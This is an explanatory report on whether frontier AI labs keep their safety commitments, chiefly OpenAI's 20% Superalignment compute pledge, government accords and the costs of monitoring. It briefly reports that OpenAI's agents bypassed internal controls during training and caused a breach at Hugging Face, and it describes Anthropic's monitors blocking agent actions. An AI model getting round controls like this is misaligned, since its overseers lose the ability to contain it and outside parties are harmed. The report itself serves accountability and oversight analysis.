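# Security commitments at frontier AI labs: computing power for safety and security teams, the timing of assessments, and undisclosed flaws

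## What have AI labs promised, and what makes a promise checkable?

Frontier AI labs are companies that develop AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Since 2023 they have publicly promised to give their safety staff computing power, test models before release, and be open about flaws and accidents. Some laws now require labs to report incidents, but most of these promises are voluntary and use wording that the labs wrote or agreed to. Much of that wording, though not all, gives outsiders no way to check whether a lab kept its promise.

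### Compute and the teams that want it

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips. People measure it in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or in chips available over a period. A lab owns or rents a limited number of chips and uses them for nearly everything it does, including training new models, answering customers' queries, and running experiments to decide what to train next. Safety research needs chips too. Testing whether a large model hides its mistakes requires running the model, perhaps many thousands of times, and may require training altered copies for comparison. Managers therefore have to ration chips, and any chip-hours used for safety experiments are unavailable for products or training runs.

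Watching models also costs compute. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported the price of OpenAI's new monitoring; on a job of 100 chip-hours, an overhead of that size comes to 20 more. (The figure is unrelated to OpenAI's better-known pledge of 2023, which was a fifth of its compute for work on controlling future AI.)

A safety team studies and reduces the harm that a lab's models could do. A security team protects the lab's networks, code, data and model weights from intruders, insiders and, lately, the lab's own AI agents. Model weights are the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, and anyone who copies them has the model. People often call both jobs "security", which makes the record confusing because most promises of compute went to safety teams. When Anthropic reinforced its security in August 2026, it did so with staff,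 moving about 150 product engineers to the work, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*.

Safety and security work overlap when the possible intruder is the lab's own model. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had bypassed internal controls during training and caused a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) alone. It now divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by its own staff) and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. Early on, when nobody can be sure that a model does what its developers intend, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. These stages matter because a lab can keep the letter of a promise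 to test "before release" and still have used the model in-house for months.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

A safety framework is a lab's published set of rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for them, High and Critical. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open unprecedented routes to such harm, and OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards while developing it.

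The rules had a practical effect in August 2026. OpenAI's early tests of a coming model, Astra, could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, with little or no human guidance, it can find unknown flaws in secure systems or attack well-defended targets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI then isolated its test environments, restricted network access, strengthened encryption of the weights, and paused Astra work that fell short of the new requirements. OpenAI did this before it had settled the model's classification.

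OpenAI interprets its own Preparedness Framework and can change it. Under the 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided that overall risk does not rise. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting the whole document by August 2026.

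Anthropic has changed its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, more than once. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin charged that the third version abandons the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Calvin's wider criticism by listing costly choices the company had made, including a delay to its Mythos model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts the exchange. Anthropic publishes its revisions. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since the previous report, including new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Readers can therefore see when a threshold has changed, but only Anthropic decides whether to change it.

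A system card is the report a lab publishes on one model's tests, risks and safeguards. Google calls its version a model card. These cards now serve as the "transparency reports" that Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) described as one of the first promises labs made to a government.

### Announcements and commitments to governments

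The simplest kind of promise is a company's own announcement. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI promised, on terms it set alone, to regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and it released six immediately. It called them an initial set that did not cover every known case, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026).

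Promises to governments at least involve a second party. The first set dates from 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the terms in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple followed in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024). WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) summarises a fuller version of the commitments, which mentioned "red-teaming", which means simulating attacks or misuse to find weaknesses first.

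On 21 May 2024, sixteen organisations, including xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung Electronics and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep risks below those thresholds.

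There was already reason to doubt that labs would keep such promises without enforcement. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to give government testers access to their systems before deployment. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

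The newest set is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" being the Trump administration's name for AI in general). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* names the industry signatories: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which later White House statements list under SpaceX. President Trump signed too. The companies made four commitments:

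1. Run internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. Empower an internal team to make sure that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. Designate an independent committee of the board to oversee the work and receive the reports.

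The table quotes the three texts side by side. The Accord's wording comes from The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes the document at length.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release" | "internal and external red-teaming of frontier AI models and systems" | "independent assessments of whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" |
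| Security | "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights" | The same phrase, word for word | "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" |
| Reporting | "publicly reporting their AI systems' capabilities, limitations" and proper uses | "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and proper uses | A board committee is to "receive reports from the teams operating the controls" and from auditors |
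| Flaws found by outsiders | "facilitating third-party discovery and reporting of vulnerabilities" | "incentivize third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities" | Not among the four commitments |

Over three years, the promised checks moved earlier. The 2023 text covers testing before release, the Seoul signatories added assessment "as appropriate, before and during training", and the Accord's controls apply throughout training. However, the audience for the results shrank. It was the public in 2023 and at Seoul, though Seoul made an exception for material that would raise risk or disproportionately expose commercial secrets. Under the Accord's four commitments, the reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and none requires anyone to publish an auditor's findings.

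The Accord also had no dates until 3 December 2026, when they were added after a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The deadline for the board review is less firm. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by 31 January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noticed that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. This is a larger gap, because a company could meet its own deadline by signing a contract on 31 December with no audit done.

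The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*) and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The parties did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, so six auditors could examine six different things (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The Center for AI Safety, in *AISN #83*, judged that the four commitments go little further than what the labs had already promised. It saw more potential in a side clause under which the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards, which antitrust law might otherwise deter them from doing. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring grouped the Accord with the 2023 commitments and noted that it leaves legislation for later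 (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026).

The government runs a separate voluntary review of frontier models under an executive order of 2 June 2026. Advocacy groups complained in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the rules of that review were confidential. If the rules stay secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a lab has followed them.

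### Five questions to ask of a promise

To check a promise, an outsider needs to know how much was promised, out of what total, over what period, to whom, and who verifies it.

A promise to increase something is hard to check unless it states the amount. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was increasing the compute it devotes to understanding how its systems reason and act. It gave no figure, so any increase, however small, would satisfy that.

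A percentage means little unless the lab says what it is a percentage of. In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research went to safety work. It also published a figure of 12%, which two outlets explained differently. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported that safety's share rose to 12% in research carried out by AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gave 12% as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven research, which is not a measure of safety work. Neither percentage measures safety's share of all the company's chips, including those that serve customers.

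Checking a promise requires knowing what period it covers. Anthropic's estimate covered one week, 13 to 20 July 2026. That week may have been typical or flattering, and only a longer series would show which. The transfer of 150 engineers is similarly hard to judge, because it might last a month or be permanent.

A checkable promise specifies who or what will receive the compute or information. "Safety" can mean a research team, a monitoring system that a product needs anyway, or work that also advances capability. When compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, which lowers its safety figure. Another lab could count the same compute as safety work and report a higher figure. A promise to disclose should specify whether the lab will tell the public, a regulator, or its board.

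It also matters who checks a promise. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined (a bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws). The target date was 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) marks the goal as completed on 6 October, but the company graded its own work. Anthropic has proposed a stronger check for its compute figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to have outside evaluators, embedded in the company, monitor such measures.

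The same questions apply to promises that don't involve chips. For a safety assessment, the quantity is the set of tests, the total is the set of models that must take them, and the period is the time between the tests and the release. The table applies all five questions to two real promises. One is the Seoul signatories' promise to assign "sufficient resources" to their safety commitments. The other is Anthropic's new deadline for publishing flaws it finds in other people's software, described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026).

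| | "Sufficient resources" (Seoul) | The 30-day deadline (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| What quantity? | "Sufficient" | Publication after 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for the rest |
| Of what total? | None stated | Flaws reported to vendors and maintainers, except AI findings that no human has reviewed |
| Over what period? | None stated | Reports sent on or after 1 January 2027 |
| To whom? | Whoever holds the safety roles inside the company | The vendor or maintainer first, then the public |
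| Checked by whom? | Each company explains "how, if at all" outsiders take part | Maintainers, who know when a report reached them, and readers of a public dashboard |

Only spending nothing would clearly break the Seoul promise. Anthropic's promise can be broken on a particular day, although it is weaker for critical infrastructure and flaws in internet protocols, where the company will agree a timeline with the vendor case by case. The maintainer who received a report can also tell when it is overdue, but someone who reads only the published reports cannot. Anthropic has already passed its existing 90-day limit on some serious reports that remain undisclosed, and it is now giving their maintainers 30 more days.

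## Did OpenAI deliver the computing power it promised its Superalignment team?

Two press investigations found that OpenAI did not deliver the promised computing power. People who worked on the Superalignment team, or closely with it, told reporters that it got a small fraction of what OpenAI had appeared to promise in July 2023. OpenAI says that it still upholds the promise, and that the promise runs over several years and covers safety work across the company. The dispute remains unresolved because OpenAI gave a percentage, a total and a period without explaining how they fit together.

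### The pledge of July 2023

OpenAI made the promise on 5 July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new research team. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, and this team was to work out how to do that for superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and admitted that it had no way of controlling it. Its existing methods relied on people judging a model's answers, which people cannot do reliably once they no longer understand the work. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems. Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were put in charge of the team.

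The plan depended on compute, and Leike summarized it as turning compute into alignment. OpenAI wanted to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, test whether people could trust it, and then run it on a vast scale. The intermediate steps also needed compute, because models would help people check the work of other models, and automated tools would search a model's internals for signs of problems.

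OpenAI stated its promise twice on the same page. In the opening paragraph, right after introducing the team and its leaders, it said it was dedicating 20% of the compute it had secured to date "to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on aligning superintelligence, called the team its main research bet, and said it expected many other teams to contribute. It also said the new team's work was in addition to its existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to address misuse, bias and similar risks. The mention of other teams and the distinction between new and existing work both became important a year later.

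That summer, in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of a podcast on AI risk research, Leike explained that "secured" meant all the compute OpenAI could use at that moment plus everything it had on order. He repeated the definition in August on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, and added that the compute was for the alignment problem and "not necessarily for this particular team". He said another group that was good at running methods at scale might end up using much of it. His own team had about 20 people and might reach 30 by the end of the year.

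Leike told AXRP that the 20% figure had to be big enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but not so big that people would doubt the company could deliver it, since it also needed chips to train its next models. He thought the commitment was the largest single investment anyone had made in alignment, and plausibly larger than all the others together.

Leike was vaguer about what would happen as OpenAI bought more chips. Asked whether the team's share would stay roughly constant, he said it depended on how things went, since the team might need less than its allocation or might have to ask for more. An 80,000 Hours listener had pointed out that a fifth of the compute secured by mid-2023 could soon be small compared with everything OpenAI would own later. Leike answered that the commitment should be compared with earlier spending on alignment, and that it was far more than a threefold increase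 on that.

Outsiders tended to drop these qualifications. That July, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". This wording changed both the total from which the 20% was drawn and the recipient.

### How the team ended

The team lost its most powerful advocate, Sutskever, within five months. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Sutskever said he regretted his part in the firing, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever left the board and, according to people familiar with the team, never came back to work. In December the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a small-scale version of humans supervising superintelligence.

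Sutskever announced his departure on Tuesday 14 May 2024, and Leike announced his the next day. That Friday, Leike explained his decision in posts on X, which CNN (2024) reported. He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities until he reached a breaking point. "Sometimes we were struggling for compute," he wrote, and the research was getting harder and harder to do. He did not say how large the shortage was. In reply, Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

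OpenAI confirmed to CNN that it had begun dissolving the team "in recent weeks" and was moving its members into other research groups, which it said would serve the same goals better. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) gives the same timing. If the company's dates are right, it started winding the team down before either leader announced his departure, so the dissolution was not simply a reaction to their leaving. By late August, Fortune (2024) listed eight more departures, including the co-founder John Schulman and Collin Burns, who in 2023 had led the team's work on how models generalise from easy tasks to hard ones.

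### What insiders told reporters

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), published four days after Leike's posts, gave the first detailed account of the shortage. About six anonymous sources who knew the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never set aside the 20%. They said the team drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and received far less than 20%.

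Between those quarterly meetings, OpenAI's researchers could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra chips for new projects. The sources said senior managers routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. One source said the shortage prevented the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

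Managers rejected the team's requests for compute while its total was still far below 20%, which is stronger evidence that OpenAI didn't keep its promise than the small first-year budget is. A new team of about 20 people can't sensibly use a fifth of a large company's chips, and Leike had said in July 2023 that they were still working out how to spend the compute wisely. That could explain a low budget, but not the rejection of requests the team had made.

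All the sources agreed that the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023, but they disagreed about when the problems began. Five said that access to compute got worse after the November board crisis, when the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share. One disputed this and said the problems had been there from the start; on that account, OpenAI announced the pledge without ever budgeting for it.

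The first published estimate of the actual share came almost two years later, in April 2026, when Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker reported that the team had received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*). Their sources were four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. A researcher on the team said that most of this compute was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

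According to the same investigation, Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she said so, it supports the lone source who told Kahn that the shortage had existed from the beginning. It is also hard to reconcile with Leike's explanation in 2023 that OpenAI had picked 20% partly because it could realistically deliver that much. The pledge had been useful to the company. It appeared in what was partly a job advertisement, and Leike told The New Yorker that it was "a pretty effective retention tool".

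All of these accounts except Leike's are anonymous, because the sources feared for their jobs or for shares that OpenAI's exit agreements put at risk at the time. The four people in the later report may overlap with Kahn's six, so there may be fewer than ten separate witnesses. They also had reason to resent how the company had treated them. thezvi, who harshly criticizes OpenAI's conduct here, thought The New Yorker's article was mostly fair but sometimes written to make events look suspicious. Still, the two investigations agree on the main point, and a team would know whether its own requests for chips had succeeded.

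### One or two per cent of what?

The team's members were less well placed to know the company's total compute, on which the 1% to 2% figure is based. The New Yorker's phrase is "of the company's compute", whereas the pledge was a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Secured compute included chips on order, so at first it was larger than what OpenAI had running. As the company kept buying, its running total would have caught up with the 2023 figure and then passed it.

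News summaries blurred this distinction. Tech Brew compared a pledge of "a fifth of its computing power" with a delivery of 1% to 2%, as if both were shares of one total. The comparison is a fair rough guide to the team's first months, when the two totals were probably not very different, but it becomes less exact with each new data centre.

The age of the hardware adds another uncertainty, because an hour on an old chip does less work than an hour on a new one. If the four people counted chips or chip-hours without adjusting for speed, the team's share of the actual computation was lower than 1% to 2%. It is unclear from the published passage whether they made that adjustment. None of this could raise the share from 2% to 20%, but it matters for the smaller versions of the pledge.

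### OpenAI's reply

On 22 July 2024, five members of the U.S. Senate (2024), including Brian Schatz, sent Altman twelve questions. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was dedicating. A footnote cited the original announcement and Kahn's article.

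Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered on 31 July that the company would keep its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had always meant the commitment for safety work across the company, not for a single team. He didn't say how much OpenAI had allocated so far. Altman repeated the point the next day in a post on X, which Engadget reproduced in *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*.

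The wording shifted at each step:

| | Share | Of what total | Over what period | For what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, opening paragraph | 20% | Compute secured to date | None stated | "This effort", just after naming the team |
| Announcement, later paragraph | 20% | Compute secured to date | The next four years | Superintelligence alignment |
| Senators' question | 20% | OpenAI's computing resources | None stated | Research on AI safety |
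| Kwon's reply | At least 20% | Compute secured by July 2023 | Several years | Safety work across the company |
| Altman's post | At least 20% | "The computing resources" | None stated | "Safety efforts across the entire company" |

The senators made their question easier to answer by asking about AI safety in general, although the announcement they cited was about superintelligence alignment. Kwon could then answer in the same broad terms. Altman left out "secured to date", so he appeared to promise a fifth of all the computing power OpenAI owned, which is much more than the company had offered in 2023, and for a much broader purpose.

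OpenAI is right that it did not pledge the compute to the Superalignment team alone. It wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, and Leike told 80,000 Hours the same thing within weeks, long before anyone accused the company of breaking its word. The New Yorker therefore oversimplifies when it describes the pledge as compute that the team would get, though the announcement's opening paragraph is easy to read that way.

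Whether OpenAI met its target depends partly on what counts as "safety" work. OpenAI promised the compute for one specific problem, how to align systems much smarter than people, and described that work as additional to its existing safety efforts. Stopping ChatGPT from helping with crimes is safety work, but it isn't the work that OpenAI promised the compute for. If all safety work counts, OpenAI could meet the target partly with work it would have done anyway because its products need it. Even the monitoring whose cost Constantin reported in August 2026 might qualify. Altman has broadened the category further, telling The New Yorker, according to Tech Brew, that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

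The reported refusals also weaken Kwon's reply. If the compute was for superintelligence alignment in general and not for the Superalignment team, other teams should have been using it for that work while the Superalignment team went short. That could have happened, since Leike had imagined his researchers inventing methods and another group scaling them up. But the methods had to come first, and in July 2023 he did not think any of them was ready to run at scale. OpenAI could answer the objection by naming the other teams and saying how much compute they used, but Kwon did neither in his reply.

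### The pledge in numbers

Even with the recipient settled, the amount promised is ambiguous. One of Kahn's sources said the team never had clear metrics for calculating it. The promise might have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth.

A hypothetical example shows how much these interpretations differ. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. If OpenAI owed alignment research a fifth of that compute for all four years, it owed 20 units a year, or 80 in total. If it owed only a fifth of one year's work, the total was 20 units, which it could have provided evenly at 5 units a year or mostly at the end, with 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last. Many outsiders understood the promise as larger than any of these, with alignment research getting a fifth of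 whatever compute OpenAI owned each year.

If the company's total capacity triples every year, it grows from 100 units in the first year to 300, 900 and 2,700. That rate is an illustration, but frontier labs have been growing fast enough for it to show the effect. The table shows how many units the team is owed each year under each reading, with the share of that year's capacity in brackets.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
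|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of current capacity | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
| 5 units every year | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
| Most of it in year four | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 |

The largest total is 40 times the smallest. The phrase "secured to date" accounts for most of that gap because it ties the promise to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. A constant 20 units is 20% of the company's capacity in the first year but less than 1% by the fourth. Delay makes the promise even easier to keep, since those 17 units would have taken up 17% of capacity in the first year but only 0.6% in the fourth.

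OpenAI could have intended to keep its promise and still planned to deliver most of the computing power late. Leike told AXRP that he wanted the automated alignment researcher mostly finished after three years, and the point of having one was to run it as much as possible, so a sincere plan would have used most of its compute near the end. But it would still have needed a team in the meantime, with enough chips to develop the methods.

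### Which readings survive

About ten and a half months, or 0.87 of a year, passed between the announcement and the news that the team had been disbanded. At 20 units a year, the team should have received about 17 units in that time. The New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2%, applied to a capacity of 100 units a year, comes to between 0.9 and 1.7 units. If the reported figures are even roughly right, the team received a tenth or less of what it should have. OpenAI could have kept to the rate of 20 units a year only if other teams had used the remaining 15 or 16 units on the same problem.

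The 5-unit reading is harder to rule out, since Kahn's sources said only that the team got nothing close to 20%, which would also be true of a team that got 5%. The later figure is more useful. For 2% of the company's compute to equal 5 units a year, OpenAI would have needed to average 250 units over the period, two and a half times everything it had, or had on order, when it made the pledge. If capacity instead grew smoothly from 100 units, at a pace that would triple it in a year, the average over those months would be about 170 units, and the team's share would be roughly 1.7 to 3.3 units a year. So the team probably did not get 5 units a year either, but this conclusion depends on how fast OpenAI's capacity was growing and on how well four people knew its total.

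Reporters have found nothing that rules out OpenAI delivering the compute late. A first year at 1% or 2% is consistent with late delivery, and because the team closed after ten and a half months, its experience doesn't show what OpenAI will do in the fourth year. On the most forgiving reading, OpenAI has not yet broken its promise and could still keep it at modest cost by putting enough compute into superintelligence alignment before the four years end on 5 July 2027. Kwon's version of the promise, which runs over several years, doesn't commit the company even to that date. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI kept its promise only if it published how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and what it has counted towards the 20% since.

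## How much computing power goes to safety work now, and can outsiders check it?

Anthropic estimates that about 6% of its research compute went to safety work in one week of July 2026. OpenAI says that monitoring its models, a narrower activity, adds about 20% to the compute used for the work being monitored. The percentages are measured against different totals and cover different activities, so they don't show which company devotes more compute to safety. Readers can't confirm either figure from published material. Both companies have recently given a few outside evaluators access, but on agreed terms that limit what the evaluators may see and publish.

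### Anthropic's estimate

Anthropic published its estimate of the compute it uses for safety work in September 2026, alongside figures on how much of its research is done by AI and how closely it oversees its AI agents. The estimate compared safety work with the total compute Anthropic used for AI research and development. Safety work included alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The Indian Express reported that Anthropic called the estimate conservative because it had counted dual-purpose work as capability work.

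That rule could make a large difference. If a tenth of the research compute served both purposes equally, and Anthropic had counted half of that tenth as safety work, safety's share would have been 11% instead of 6% for the same experiments.

News reports differ on the meaning of the 12% figure that Anthropic published at the same time. Infobae, The Indian Express and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* agree with Soni that it was safety's share of the compute used for AI-led research, so EconoTimes, which reads it differently, is probably wrong. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* makes a different error in saying that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's "computing resources" went to "safety monitoring". The percentages are of research compute only, and the safety work was mostly research and testing, judging by the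 examples Infobae lists.

Given the two percentages, AI-led research can't have used much more than half of Anthropic's research compute that week. If it had, its safety work alone would have exceeded 6% of the total.

Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a broad instruction, with a human overseeing it. That 26% is a share of work, not of compute, and it comes from a different month. But if AI-led research had also used 26% of the compute in July, safety's share of the remaining research would have been:

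(6% − 0.26 × 12%) ÷ 0.74 ≈ 3.9%

On the same assumption, Claude was leading research that used about half of Anthropic's safety compute. People would then have a lot of AI-led safety research to check, possibly with the help of other AIs. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that using AI systems to evaluate AI-produced work poses a related risk for its measurements.

Converting 6% of research compute into a share of Anthropic's total compute requires knowing how much of the total goes to research. Safety research used 3% of the total if research used half of it, and 4% if research used two-thirds.

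Even a precise figure for safety's share of compute would be an imperfect measure of effort, as Anthropic points out. A low share wouldn't prove neglect, because some safety research relies more on human expertise than on chips, and it usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. A team studying a small model closely might also learn more than one running thousands of tests on a large model.

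Changes over time would be more informative, and Anthropic plans to publish these measures regularly, The Indian Express reported. The total amount of research compute would also help. If it quadrupled while safety's share fell from 6% to 3%, safety researchers would have twice as much compute as before. Anthropic also expects the figures to shift if companies coordinate to slow frontier development, since they would then use their chips differently.

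### What monitoring costs OpenAI

OpenAI's 20% figure dates from August 2026, when the company was tightening its controls after the Hugging Face breach. Constantin reported that OpenAI had begun running a new monitoring system on its riskiest work and had promised not to bill customers for the extra computing power.

The overhead applies only to monitored work, so monitoring's share of OpenAI's total compute depends on how much work it monitors. The table starts with 100 units of ordinary compute and adds the compute used for monitoring.

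| Portion of work monitored | Units spent on monitoring | Monitoring's share of the new total |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 2 | 2.0% |
| Half | 10 | 9.1% |
| All of it | 20 | 16.7% |

A 20% monitoring overhead accounts for at most a sixth of total compute, and much less if OpenAI monitors only its riskiest jobs. Coverage has been growing, and by November OpenAI was monitoring frontier models in most internal and external deployment settings, including every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. The August figure may not apply to all of this, because reviewing a short answer to a customer is a different job from following an agent that works for hours.

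Anthropic has described its internal monitoring by the number of actions it checks, which doesn't show how much compute the monitoring used. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on its main internal platform, and an automated monitor screened each action before an agent carried it out. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 that month. A second system reviewed records afterwards, flagged one or two transcripts per thousand, and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers, according to Business Today.

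It is debatable whether monitoring belongs in the same total as safety research. Monitoring may stop an agent from doing damage without helping anyone understand why the agent tried. A lab whose agents can break into other companies' systems also needs monitoring just to keep operating. If a lab counts monitoring as safety work, its safety total will rise as it runs more agents, even if its alignment researchers get no more computing power.

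In early 2026, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said more broadly that "long-term, foundational research" accounted for most of the company's compute and investment, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). He was rejecting a claim by ten current and former employees that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT.

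OpenAI's researchers had to apply to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company said that executives often turned down requests from researchers who didn't work on language models, or granted them too little compute to test an idea properly. These complaints resemble what Kahn's sources said about the Superalignment team, but were not specifically about safety research.

Both accounts could be true if long-term research takes most of the compute and a few large projects take most of that share. Chen said nothing specific about safety. He named an automated researcher as the goal of OpenAI's long-term research, which could speed up either alignment or capability work.

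### Staff as a second measure

Staff numbers might reflect some of the safety work that compute figures leave out, but they depend on who counts as safety staff, and reorganisations can make that harder to decide. In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety teams with research. Johannes Heidecke, who ran its Safety Systems group, left during the change, according to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026). OpenAI put the safety functions under Mia Glaese and made Saachi Jain interim head of Safety Systems.

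Joshua Achiam, who had led teams concerned with safety and OpenAI's mission, announced the same month that he was leaving the company after almost nine years. He said he had been considering it for some time and thought he could work on AI safety from outside a frontier lab. His explanation doesn't suggest that he left because of the reorganisation.

The merger could help safety work if it puts safety researchers closer to the people who train the models and control the chips. It could also leave safety researchers without a senior manager whose main job is to argue for their share of computing power.

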